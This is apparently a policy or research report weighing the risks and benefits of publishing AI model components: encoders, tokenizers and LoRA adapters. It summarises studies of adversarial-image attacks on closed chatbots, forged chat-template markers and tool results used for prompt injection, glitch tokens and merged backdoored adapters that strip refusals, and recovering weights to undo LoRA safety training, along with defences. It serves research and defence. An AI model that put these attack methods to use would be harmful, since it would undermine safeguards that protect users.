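Public encoders as a group clearly help attackers. Any releaser can argue that one more encoder adds little to those already available, and the collection will keep growing if every releaser does. DINOv2 and InternVL3 added 13 or 14 percentage points against the two strongest GPT-6 models, which suggests that a new kind of encoder can still help attackers.

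Success without the product's own encoder weakens the case that withholding it protects the product. M-Attack-V2 succeeds in 97% of cases on Claude Sonnet 5.5 by the lenient measure, so knowing the real encoder could add at most 3 percentage points on that test. Keeping the encoder secret would give Anthropic very little protection against an attacker who can use a budget of 16/255 and needs only a roughly matching description.

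Keeping an encoder secret could matter more where attacks using substitutes do badly. On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 53% of cases in the larger test, so a better-informed attacker could gain up to 47 percentage points. It succeeded in 13% with a perturbation limit of 4/255, leaving up to 87 points to gain, and it matched every keyword in 20%, leaving up to 80. The real gains could be far smaller, since in the Thales experiments even attackers with the exact encoder usually failed to obtain their chosen description.

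No published test has compared attackers using a closed product's real encoder with attackers using only public substitutes, because outsiders don't have the real one. The company could make this comparison before publishing the encoder by running the strongest current attack on its own product twice, once with public substitutes and once with the real encoder added. The difference in success rate, measured at small and large budgets and with strict and lenient scoring, would estimate how much the release helps that attack.

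## Evidence from published tokenizers

Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary by counting strings in a large body of text, so publishing it reveals something about that text, though it doesn't give an attacker a gradient. Some vocabulary entries also make models behave strangely. Others mark who is speaking in a conversation, and an attacker may be able to fake these markers.

### How a vocabulary is built

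Most language models use byte-pair encoding, as Hayase, Liu and colleagues explain in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024). The procedure starts with single bytes, which in English text are mostly single letters. It counts every pair of neighbouring units, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit and adds that unit to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. It doesn't usually join units across word boundaries.

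Suppose the text contains only "cat" (6 times), "hat" (5 times) and "can" (4 times), and the developer wants three merges. The developer then adds a website where "can" appears 3 more times.

| Merge | Without the website | With the website |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "at" (11 occurrences) | "ca" (13 occurrences) |
| 2 | "cat" (6) | "can" (7) |
| 3 | "hat" (5) | "cat" (6) |

Three more copies of one word changed every merge. Someone who sees only the second list can work out that "can" was more common than "cat", and the presence of "can" in the vocabulary is evidence that the developer used the website. In a real vocabulary of 200,000 entries, common words appear no matter which websites the developer uses, so the informative entries are rare strings that only just made the list.

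### Estimating the mix of training data

Hayase and colleagues used the order of the merges to estimate how much of a tokenizer's training text was in each language and how much was computer code. In GPT-4o's list, merge number 52 joins a semicolon to a line break. Lines often end that way in code but rarely in other writing, so the training text must have contained a lot of code.

To get numbers, they counted pairs in sample texts of each kind and looked for the mixture that would produce the observed order. Suppose one pair appears 10 times on a page of English and 4 times on a page of code, while another appears 2 times and 12 times. If the tokenizer merged the second pair first, and English made up a share s of the text, then

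2s + 12(1 − s) ≥ 10s + 4(1 − s),

so s is at most one half. Every merge produces many such inequalities. Sampling noise means that they can't all hold exactly, so the method finds the mixture that violates them least.

The estimates were very accurate for tokenizers that the team trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points per language. With five kinds of English text, which share most of their vocabulary, it was about 1.3 points. The error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points when the sample texts came from Wikipedia and the tokenizer's text came from the wider web. This test is the closest to a real attack, because outsiders don't have samples of a company's actual data.

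The method estimated that the text used to build commercial tokenizers was 62.6% code and 3.2% non-English for GPT-3.5, 39.0% non-English for GPT-4o, and 57.5% code for the first two generations of Claude. Companies usually keep such proportions secret. However, a model's training data may differ from the text used to build its tokenizer. For Meta's original Llama, the method estimated 23.1% books, whereas Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta built the tokenizer on different text.

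### Testing for a particular website

Membership inference has a narrower aim, which is to determine whether the developer used a particular document or website. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, trained tokenizers on half of 4,133 websites and tried to tell which half they had used. Their best attack trains 96 more tokenizers, some with a given website and some without, and identifies tokens that tend to appear only when the website is included. It then checks the target tokenizer's vocabulary for those tokens. Training the 96 tokenizers took a little over two hours.

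Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, improved on this with at most 20 extra tokenizers. They measured how much of a website's text the target tokenizer represents with rare tokens. The table gives each attack's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen included website above a randomly chosen excluded one (0.5 is guessing). The table also gives the share of included websites each attack found when it wrongly flagged 1% of the excluded ones.

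| Vocabulary size | AUC, Tong and colleagues | AUC, Jain and colleagues | Found, Tong and colleagues | Found, Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| 140,000 | 0.736 | 0.816 | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| 200,000 | 0.771 | 0.875 | 34.6% | 36.8% |

Larger vocabularies leak more because they have room for rarer strings. Larger websites are also easier to detect. Tong and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.882 for websites with 800 to 1,200 pages at the largest vocabulary size.

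A positive result is more trustworthy when the developer used a larger share of the candidate websites. If the developer used 500 of 1,000 candidates, the newer attack would correctly flag about 184 and wrongly flag 5. If the developer used only 50, the attack would correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag 9 or 10, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

Removing rare tokens from the vocabulary is only a partial defence. When Tong and colleagues removed tokens that appeared fewer than 64 times in the training text, their attack's AUC fell from 0.771 to 0.717 at the largest size, with little loss of efficiency. Jain and colleagues retuned their attack for the same defence and still reached 0.768. Lowering the AUC to about 0.59 required removing roughly 115,000 tokens.

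Both teams scored their attacks only on tokenizers that researchers had trained, and assumed that the attacker knows the training procedure and can collect similar text. For commercial tokenizers, Tong and colleagues only compared the vocabularies. The two most similar, those of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3, shared only 38.5% of their combined entries. The comparison shows that commercial vocabularies contain distinctive tokens, but not that the attack would correctly identify the websites those tokens came from.

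### Under-trained tokens

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, often on different text. A string can be frequent enough to enter the vocabulary but rare or missing in the model's training text. The model's lookup table still has a row of numbers for that token, but training hardly adjusts the row. If the token turns up in a request, the model may repeat the wrong word, invent a meaning or produce gibberish. Such entries are often called glitch tokens.

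Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several long tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to a single document. Reusing another model's tokenizer leaves more tokens under-trained. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 under-trained tokens in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but only 10 in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset.

Land and Bartolo's method of finding under-trained tokens relies on open weights. In the table that converts incoming tokens into numbers, many training procedures shrink unused rows towards zero, so a row of very small numbers is suspicious. In the table that scores possible next tokens, training pushes unused rows in a similar direction, so a row that resembles those of known unused tokens is also suspicious. Land and Bartolo then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its vocabulary, and counted a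 token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. On OLMo, an open model, testing 993 tokens confirmed 175 as under-trained, while testing all 49,575 confirmed 191. In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained.

Land and Bartolo couldn't inspect the weights of closed models, so they identified possible under-trained tokens in open models and asked the closed ones to copy them exactly. Several open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen, had extended the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Land and Bartolo used their weights to find strings that OpenAI's models failed to copy. Mistral's closed "medium" model failed on strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which was consistent with other evidence that Mistral had derived it from Llama 2. For Claude 2.1, they had only the published vocabulary, but they found problem tokens by looking for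 long entries contained in even longer ones. None of these tokens caused failures in Claude 3, which has a different tokenizer.

### From the gpt-oss weights to GPT-5's training data

In September 2025, the month after OpenAI released gpt-oss, an outside researcher used its weights to study GPT-5, which has the same vocabulary. The researcher calculated the vector length of each token's row in the gpt-oss lookup table. About 936 rows had lengths of around 2, compared with more than 240 for the longest. These rows belonged mostly to reserved tokens and to bytes that almost never occur in ordinary text, so the tokens had probably never appeared in gpt-oss's training data.

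Among English tokens, the longest rows belonged to very common words and to words typical of reasoning and code. Among tokens in other scripts, many of the longest rows belonged to Chinese phrases that advertise gambling or pornography. If gpt-oss had never been trained on these phrases, their rows should have been short, and the researcher couldn't fully explain why they were long.

The researcher then tested which of the phrases GPT-5 could translate. A model receives a token as a single unit, without the characters inside it, so if it translates the token correctly, the token was presumably in its training data. The researcher asked three sizes of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and name the language of each. Each model had four attempts per token, for a total of 1,000 queries across the five models. Anthropic's Claude 4 served as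 a control and always answered correctly, so the phrases weren't too obscure to translate.

The largest GPT-5 model was right all four times on 18 of the 49 rows in the results table and wrong all four times on 19. One phrase appears in two rows, perhaps because two tokens differ only by a space. GPT-5 got two or three answers right in one row and none in the other, which shows how much can depend on the exact token or on chance.

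The researcher concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. That is reasonable if it means only that the phrases occurred somewhere in the training data. They could have come from elsewhere, because the same phrases appear in spam on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and in lists of terms for moderators to block. The failures are even harder to interpret, because GPT-5 may have seen a phrase a few times without learning what it meant, and four attempts aren't enough to distinguish that from never having seen it.

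To test whether GitHub was the source, the researcher compared the number of GitHub search results for each token with the number of correct answers from the GPT models. The rank correlation was 0.448, but with about 50 tokens, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65. The researcher acknowledged that phrases common on GitHub may be common everywhere. Comparing GitHub with other sites would have been a better test of where OpenAI got the text.

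### What the weights added

GPT-4o's vocabulary was public, and Chinese speakers noticed spam in it soon after the model's release in 2024. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* without using any of OpenAI's weights. Six experts examined the more than 1,600 tokens with at least three Chinese characters and classed 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted, mostly by gambling or adult content. GPT-4o could repeat only 54.2% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96.0% of the normal ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary lacks these tokens, could repeat the text of all of them.

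Zhang and colleagues also estimated how common the polluted text was. Tokens that enter the vocabulary earlier tend to be more frequent, so the researchers measured this relationship on public datasets and applied it to GPT-4o. They estimated that about 0.5% of its Chinese training data was related to one adult performer. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that figure, but it is more specific than the claim based on the gpt-oss weights.

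The weights therefore mainly saved time, since they made it possible to rank about 200,000 tokens without reading them. The evidence about GPT-5 came from querying GPT-5. The study didn't test whether another 50 tokens, chosen from the vocabulary alone, would have revealed less. Land and Bartolo's results also suggest that withholding the weights would have given OpenAI little protection, because other developers can train open models on a published vocabulary and so supply a substitute lookup table.

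An open model's weights can reveal more about it than its vocabulary alone. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of ethically concerning words that left a strong pattern in the output table of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which suggests that these words were over-represented in its training data. Such a result applies to a closed model only if the two models share training data or weights.

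### Imitating control tokens

Developers publish chat templates in which ordinary strings stand for reserved tokens. These tokens mark where each message starts and whether it comes from the developer, the user or a tool such as a search engine. If an attacker types one of the strings in a message, or plants it in a web page that the model reads, the tokenizer may convert it into the reserved token. The model then can't distinguish the attacker's text from a genuine message by the developer or a tool.

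In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested the tokenizers of 256 popular open-weight chat models and found that, by default, all of them let text in a message imitate the model's own markers. The usual fix is a setting that makes the tokenizer treat special tokens in messages as plain text. With that setting on, 56.6% of the tokenizers still allowed the imitation, mostly because their developers hadn't registered the markers for tool use and reasoning as special tokens.

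Yang and colleagues propose a defence in which one part of the software inserts the reserved tokens directly by number and another converts messages into tokens. The

 second part has no entry that links any string to a reserved token, so an attacker who knows every marker still cannot produce one by typing it. The models' accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed about the same (89.1% before, 88.9% after).

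However, unforgeable markers don't stop every attack that imitates them. The team hid the same instruction in different kinds of text and measured how often five open models followed it.

| How the attacker introduced the instruction | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user message | 99.9% | 92.8% |
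| Forged developer message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

In most of these attacks, how a marker looked mattered more than its reserved token. The defence made forged developer messages more effective, because the marker's text stayed in the user's message, where the models were more inclined to act on it. The defence worked much better against forged tool results, but only two of the five models had a tool role to test.

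The defence also helped more when the developer had told the model to treat the user's message as data. With that warning, Llama-3.1-8B followed the plain instruction 4.1% of the time but the forged user message 98.3% of the time. Nameless tokenization cut the rate for the forged message to 50.0%.

These results don't show how much an attacker gains from a published template. The misspelled markers were altered copies of the real ones, so whoever wrote them needed to know the originals. Yang and colleagues didn't test any closed product or an attacker who had to guess the format. A company that runs a closed product controls the software that prepares each message and could use the same defence without changing the model.

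### How serious the effects are

The best-documented effect of under-trained tokens is bad output. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten open models and counted it as a glitch token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. This broad definition covered 12% to 20% of each vocabulary, far more than the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo found with a stricter test. Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so the problem hasn't gone away. Such an error could matter if the string is a product name or a database field, but it is usually just a nuisance.

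More seriously, some evidence suggests that glitch tokens can weaken a model's refusals, at least in open models. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them. The rate fell to 6.1% when they replaced each glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spell the same text. The same repair fixed 85.1% of all glitch tokens without breaking any normal ones. It doesn't change the model's weights, and building the list of replacements took at most about two hours on eight graphics processors. A company could therefore repair a closed product that uses a published vocabulary without withdrawing the vocabulary.

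Leaks about training data mostly harm the company, which may lose a trade secret or face a lawsuit. The same leak could help a website owner who suspects that a company used their work without permission. Leaks could also affect some users, since OpenAI's vocabularies contain a token that Tong and colleagues trace to one Reddit user's data. But the token shows only that the string was common in the training text, not what the person wrote.

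None of these studies documents a real incident in which someone used a published tokenizer to harm a product's users, though one may have gone unreported. Forged tool results are probably the most plausible way to cause such harm, because an attacker could plant one in a web page and wait for somebody else's AI agent to read it.

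## Evidence from published adapters

Unlike encoders and tokenizers, which do a fixed job within a larger system, an adapter modifies a base model that somebody else may have built. How much it helps an attacker therefore depends mostly on whether they also have that base model.

### How little an adapter contains

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Ordinary further training can change every number in them. With LoRA, the developer freezes a matrix W, trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and uses

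W' = W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. In GPT-3, a typical matrix has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, B and A have 49,152 numbers each, so together they are 0.065% the size of W. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, and the whole adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model.

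For an input x, the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx. Someone who has only the adapter can compute BAx but not Wx, the output that BAx corrects. The developer can add BA to W once and store the result. The merged model then has no separate adapter file and is the same size as the original.

### Secret and public base models

An adapter for a secret base model reveals some of the base model's design, because the dimensions of B and A must match those of the weight matrices they modify. Anyone with the file can see the dimensions of those matrices and which layers the developer adapted.

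The adapter's weights may reveal more. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict an adapter's behaviour from its weights, without running the base model. For adapters to a small Llama model, the network predicted scores on a test of school science questions with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. It was much worse at identifying which emotions appeared in an adapter's training text, with an AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. But they had trained the network on many other adapters for the same base model, with known answers. An outsider can't make such adapters for a secret base model, so a single published one probably reveals little beyond the design.

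When a company instead takes a public base model and keeps its adapter secret, as Airbnb may have done with Qwen, an attacker knows W and lacks only BA. A rank-4 adapter can change the output of a GPT-3 matrix along at most 4 of 12,288 independent directions, so the public base should often be a good substitute for the product. Gupta and colleagues' experiments support this, since many of their attacks carried over between further-trained versions of one Llama model. However, a low rank doesn't guarantee a small effect, because a few directions may be enough to change whether a model refuses a request.

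An attacker may also try to copy the missing adapter. *StolenLoRA* (2025) describes querying adapted vision models with synthetic images and training a copy on the outputs. The method also worked when the copy used a different base model from the original.

*VeilTune* (2026) studied protocols meant to let one party's data train another party's adapter without exposing the adapter. In every protocol tested, the values exchanged during training were enough to copy it. When these values included the model's internal representations, an attacker could copy the adapter just by observing them, and the copies agreed with the original on 99.2% and 99.5% of examples in two tests. When the protocol exposed only output scores, observing them helped little, and the attacker had to interfere actively. Copying should be harder still for chatbot users, who normally see only text.

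### Recovering the model from before fine-tuning

A company might publish several fine-tuned versions of a model and withhold the original, perhaps because it has had no safety training. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that someone can recover the original weights from the published versions.

Suppose the company trained each version with LoRA and merged the adapter into the weights. Version i is then W'ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is an unknown matrix of low rank. With one version, the attacker can't tell which part is W, because subtracting any low-rank matrix gives another possible original. But all the versions contain the same W. The attacker therefore looks for a single matrix that differs from every version by only a low-rank amount:

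minimise Σ ‖W'ᵢ − W − Mᵢ‖², where each Mᵢ has rank at most r.

Each additional version rules out more wrong answers. The search doesn't require training data or running the model. The attacker doesn't need to know the rank in advance either, because subtracting one version from another cancels W and leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. The same subtraction can be used to identify a version with a different origin. When Horwitz and colleagues mixed a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, with others based on version 1.5, the differences between it and the others were not low-rank.

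They tested the method on three models whose original weights were public, so they could measure the error. The table gives the typical squared difference from an original weight, first for a published fine-tuned version and then for the recovered model.

| Model | Versions used | Error of a fine-tuned version | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (image classifier) | 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
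| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Mistral-7B, trained to follow instructions | 12 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Mistral-7B, then trained on preferences between answers | 8 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²² |

The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a scale where 0 means two pictures look identical, pictures from the recovered Stable Diffusion differed from the original's by 0.009, compared with 0.514 for the fine-tuned versions. The researchers took those versions from a public marketplace rather than training them themselves. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors. If a developer adds safety training only through LoRA, an attacker with enough fine-tuned versions of the model can undo it almost exactly.

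The attack needs several complete merged models. Bare adapters for a secret base aren't enough, because they don't contain W. Publishing a merged model together with its separate adapter would be the most careless combination, since anyone could then compute W = W' − BA. The method also doesn't cover training that changes all the parameters freely, as Cursor's training of Kimi did. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major model family that combined LoRA safety training with several published versions, so they were warning about a practice that developers might adopt.

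They also knew of no defence. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) have since proposed one in *LoREnc*, for models that run on phones and similar devices. Before release, the developer moves the most important low-rank part of each base matrix into the adapters. Part of each adapter then stays in protected hardware as a key. Without the key, Stable Diffusion produced meaningless pictures, and Horwitz and colleagues' method failed to recover the original weights. With the key, the model worked as before, with less than 1% overhead.

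An attacker can still try to retrain the damaged model. Ahn and colleagues measured how well the model's pictures matched their captions. The score fell from 0.267 to 0.118 after the removal, then rose to 0.231 after retraining on 100,000 examples. Retraining therefore restored about three quarters of the lost score, although it didn't reveal the original weights. The defence also can't help with versions that people have already downloaded.

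### What adapters reveal about their training data

Developers often train adapters on small, private collections, such as medical records or photographs of one person. Several studies have found that adapters can memorize individual examples despite having few parameters, usually with help from the public base model.

Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, tried to tell whether particular texts were in an adapter's training data. A model usually predicts a text better after training on it, but it also predicts ordinary phrases well without having seen them. Ran and colleagues therefore compared the model's prediction error, or loss, with and without the adapter:

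score = loss of the base model − loss of the adapted model.

If a stock phrase has a loss of 1.0 in both models, it scores 0. If a doctor's note has a loss of 3.0 in the base model and 2.0 in the adapted model, it scores 1.0, which suggests that the adapter learned from it. Comparison with the base model also improved more elaborate measures. On an adapter that Ran and colleagues trained on medical exam questions, the best attack's AUC rose from 0.689 without the base model to 0.775 with it. The best results were 0.765 for adapters trained on news articles and 0.721 for those trained on chatbot conversations.

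These adapters were trained for three passes over their data. After ten passes, some attacks came close to an AUC of 1, but the adapters had also become worse at their tasks, so a competent developer would normally stop earlier. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training, lowered the AUC by up to 0.154 with little loss of quality. The AUC on news articles also fell, from 0.765 to 0.585, when Ran and colleagues adapted only one kind of matrix in Llama 2.

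Membership tests need a candidate text to check, but some attacks produce the private material itself. Yao (2024), in *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights*, studied adapters that teach Stable Diffusion to draw a particular person when the user types a secret word. Yao's attacker had the adapter and the public base model but not the word. A separate network, trained on adapters for other people's faces, converted the adapter's weights into a substitute for the missing word. A face recogniser matched 99% of the resulting pictures to the right person, and 97% with a later version of Stable Diffusion. The attack draws a new picture of the person rather than copying a training photograph, but that difference may not matter much to someone who wanted to keep their face private. The defences Yao tried, including adding noise during training, stopped the attack only when they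 also stopped the adapter from drawing the person.

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, aimed to reproduce the pictures used for fine-tuning. They treated a fine-tuned image generator as a blend of its base model and the new pictures, so an attacker who has the base model can estimate what was added. Suppose the two contribute equally, and two pictures are equally likely under the base model, but the first is three times as likely as the second under the fine-tuned model. Under their formula, the first picture is then nine times as likely as the second under the new data alone. Exaggerating the difference this way let them extract about 20% of the fine-tuning pictures in most cases, including from models people had shared online. By default, they assumed the attacker knew the training captions.

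*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate from an adapter's weights how many pictures it was trained on. The method works because a model trained on fewer pictures tends to fit them more closely, which changes its weights more. The average error was 0.36 pictures for collections of one to six pictures, and the method was right 91.9% of the time when choosing among five sizes from 1 to 1,000. The researchers needed the base model to train comparison adapters on collections of known size.

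Language models can also memorise personal details when they are fine-tuned with an adapter. In an experiment with names and identification numbers, *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) found that models memorised about as much with LoRA as with ordinary fine-tuning, although they had gone through the data 20 times.

Most of these attacks require the adapter's weights, so keeping an adapter private protects its training data from most of them. Ran and colleagues note that commercial interfaces don't provide the internal values that their attacks use. Publishing an adapter mainly endangers the people whose data it was trained on, whereas publishing an encoder mainly endangers the users of products that contain it.

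### Tampered adapters and encoders

An attacker can also publish a component and wait for an integrator to adopt it. Adapters suit this because they are small and easy to share. According to *LoRATK* (2024), a typical adapter for Llama 2 is about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters, and that people often use them after only a quick check. The same study found that poisoned training data could reliably plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

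The hidden behaviour can survive when a user merges the tampered adapter with a useful one. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, tested this on 99 requests designed to get past a model's safety training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 98% to 99% of them before the merge and 9% to 10% afterwards. The merge had a negligible effect on the model's ordinary tasks, so a user who tested only those would not have noticed the problem. The survey's other model, a small Llama, refused at most 2% of the requests before the merge, so the evidence of lost refusals comes only from the Qwen model.

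An attacker can hide a backdoor in a copy of someone else's useful adapter instead of building their own. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes a way to do this to a published adapter without access to its training data. The attacker then redistributes the copy, which has the same structure as the original and is meant to perform the same task.

Encoders carry a similar risk. Liu and Zhang's hidden fault passed from a tampered encoder into the models built on it. Keeping the finished product's weights secret doesn't help in either case, because the attacker already knows the trigger. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) recommend scanning adapters, accepting only signed updates, and repeating safety tests after a model has been adapted. A safety test that doesn't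 include the trigger can still miss a backdoor.

### Closed frontier products and models on phones

Little of this evidence applies directly to the leading closed products. A company that keeps its base model secret has little reason to publish an adapter that outsiders can't run, and none of the confirmed cases of published parts in closed products involves an adapter. The results matter more for ordinary business products that combine an open base model with a private adapter, and for any company that uses a stranger's adapter.

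Models that run on phones are a partial exception. Ahn and colleagues point out that a device's owner can inspect its memory and analyse the stored weights. A company that ships a model this way may therefore expose both the base model and its adapters without announcing an open release. The extent of the exposure depends on how well each manufacturer, including Apple, protects those files on its devices. The phone model is also usually much smaller than the company's data-centre model, so extracting it would help an attacker against the larger model only if the two share parts or are closely related.

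## Evidence on the benefits of publishing components

Publishing a component also helps people who are not attackers. Researchers have used public encoders to make versions that resist attack, and public tokenizers to show that some customers pay several times as much as others for the same content. There is weaker evidence that outside research leads companies to fix their products, and the weakest evidence concerns the economic value of published components.

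### Encoders that resist attack

FARE, the hardened encoder that kept LLaVA's captions almost intact in Mei and colleagues' experiments, is a retrained copy of OpenAI's public CLIP. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, wanted an encoder that developers could put into an existing system without retraining anything else. Write E for the original encoder and E′ for the new one, which starts as a copy of it. The training looks for the E′ that will

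minimise the average of max ‖E′(x + δ) − E(x)‖², where no pixel changes by more than ε.

For each photograph, the software finds the small change that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the unaltered photograph. It then adjusts the new encoder to shrink that distance. The permitted changes include no change at all, so the training also keeps the two encoders' outputs close on ordinary pictures. The projector and language model therefore still receive roughly the inputs their developers trained them on.

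The retraining took about 0.2% of the computation OpenAI used to train CLIP and needed no labelled pictures. Schlarmann and colleagues made one version with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and another with 4/255, put each into LLaVA-1.5, and attacked the complete model with full knowledge of its parameters. All the attacks had a budget of 4/255. The averages below cover two captioning tests and two question-answering tests.

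| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Caption score, no attack | Caption score, attacked | Average of four tests, no attack | Average of four tests, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

The stronger version of FARE lost about 15% of the average score on ordinary pictures. Under attack, it kept about 40% of that reduced score. It did better against attacks meant to produce an exact sentence, such as a false health warning or a link to a website. LLaVA produced the attacker's sentence in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP and in none with the stronger FARE.

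Accuracy fell more on some tasks than it did on average. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the encoder alone to sort pictures into categories, average accuracy on 13 collections fell from 73.1% to 61.1%, and on satellite photographs it fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. LLaVA also got worse at judging whether an object was in a picture. A company would need to test a hardened encoder on its own customers' tasks before adopting it.

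An integrator gains most by keeping its hardened copy private. LLaVA with the stronger FARE encoder scored 105.3 on adversarial images that Schlarmann and colleagues had made using the original CLIP, compared with 40.9 when the attacker knew the hardened encoder. But the training recipe is public and takes little compute, so an attacker could train a similar encoder as a substitute.

Later attacks showed that the first results were too optimistic. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) retrained FARE for larger images and attacked it with a perturbation budget of 8/255. LLaVA with FARE had an average caption score of 39.0 under a standard attack. The score fell to 13.0 under a stronger attack, which tried several target answers and concentrated on the images that earlier attempts had failed to break.

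Malik and colleagues attribute this weakness to the requirement that FARE's output stay close to CLIP's, which makes FARE easy to install but limits how much the encoder can change. They therefore also tested public encoders whose original training on images and text had included altered pictures throughout, and trained LLaVA around them.

| LLaVA's encoder and training | Captions, no attack | Captions, strongest attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, strongest attack |
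|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Encoder hardened from the start | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on altered pictures | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The encoder hardened from the start is the same size as CLIP and beat FARE on both ordinary and altered pictures, but the integrator has to train the projector and language model to work with it. Training LLaVA on altered pictures while keeping the ordinary CLIP lowered its caption score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strongest attack still reduced the score to zero. A published robust encoder is therefore valuable, because a company may need one before it can build a robust product.

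Companies also have defences that don't depend on anyone publishing an encoder. When Malik and colleagues added random noise to each picture before LLaVA processed it, the model with ordinary CLIP did about as well under attack as the hardened models. This held even when the attacker knew the system added noise, but not when the attacker could adapt fully to the defence.

Both teams worked with small open models, so their figures may not carry over to a large commercial product. But the research shows one group of outsiders building on another's work. Schlarmann and colleagues improved on a hardened CLIP from 2023. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) used written descriptions to guide the retraining, and Malik and colleagues compared encoders that several teams had made public.

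### Finding weaknesses and getting them fixed

Outsiders used public encoders to find that closed products can describe things that aren't in a picture and can overlook prohibited content. Land and Bartolo also used open models to help find strings that OpenAI's closed models couldn't copy.

It is harder to show that developers fixed these problems. M-Attack worked less often on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5, but outsiders can't tell whether a deliberate fix was the reason. The attack worked more often on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude 3.7, so if Anthropic tried to fix the weakness, it didn't succeed.

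The record on tokenizers is also mixed. The strings that caused failures in Claude 2.1 stopped causing them after Anthropic replaced the tokenizer, but the company may have replaced it for other reasons. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's vocabulary for the GPT-5 family even though Chinese speakers had already pointed out the spam in it. OpenAI may have cleaned the training data instead, but outsiders can't check.

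Users benefit from this kind of research only if companies act on it. Until they do, a published attack may help attackers more than anyone else.

### Checking a bill

Most companies charge for language models by the token. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) presents the company's open tokenizer partly as a way to calculate what a request will cost. Customers of many other developers can do the same with the unofficial library documented in docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.7.1*, which includes vocabularies from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax.

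How much of a bill a customer can check depends on who wrote the text. A tokenizer always splits the customer's own text the same way, so the customer can count those tokens exactly, except for the few the company adds to mark the start and end of messages.

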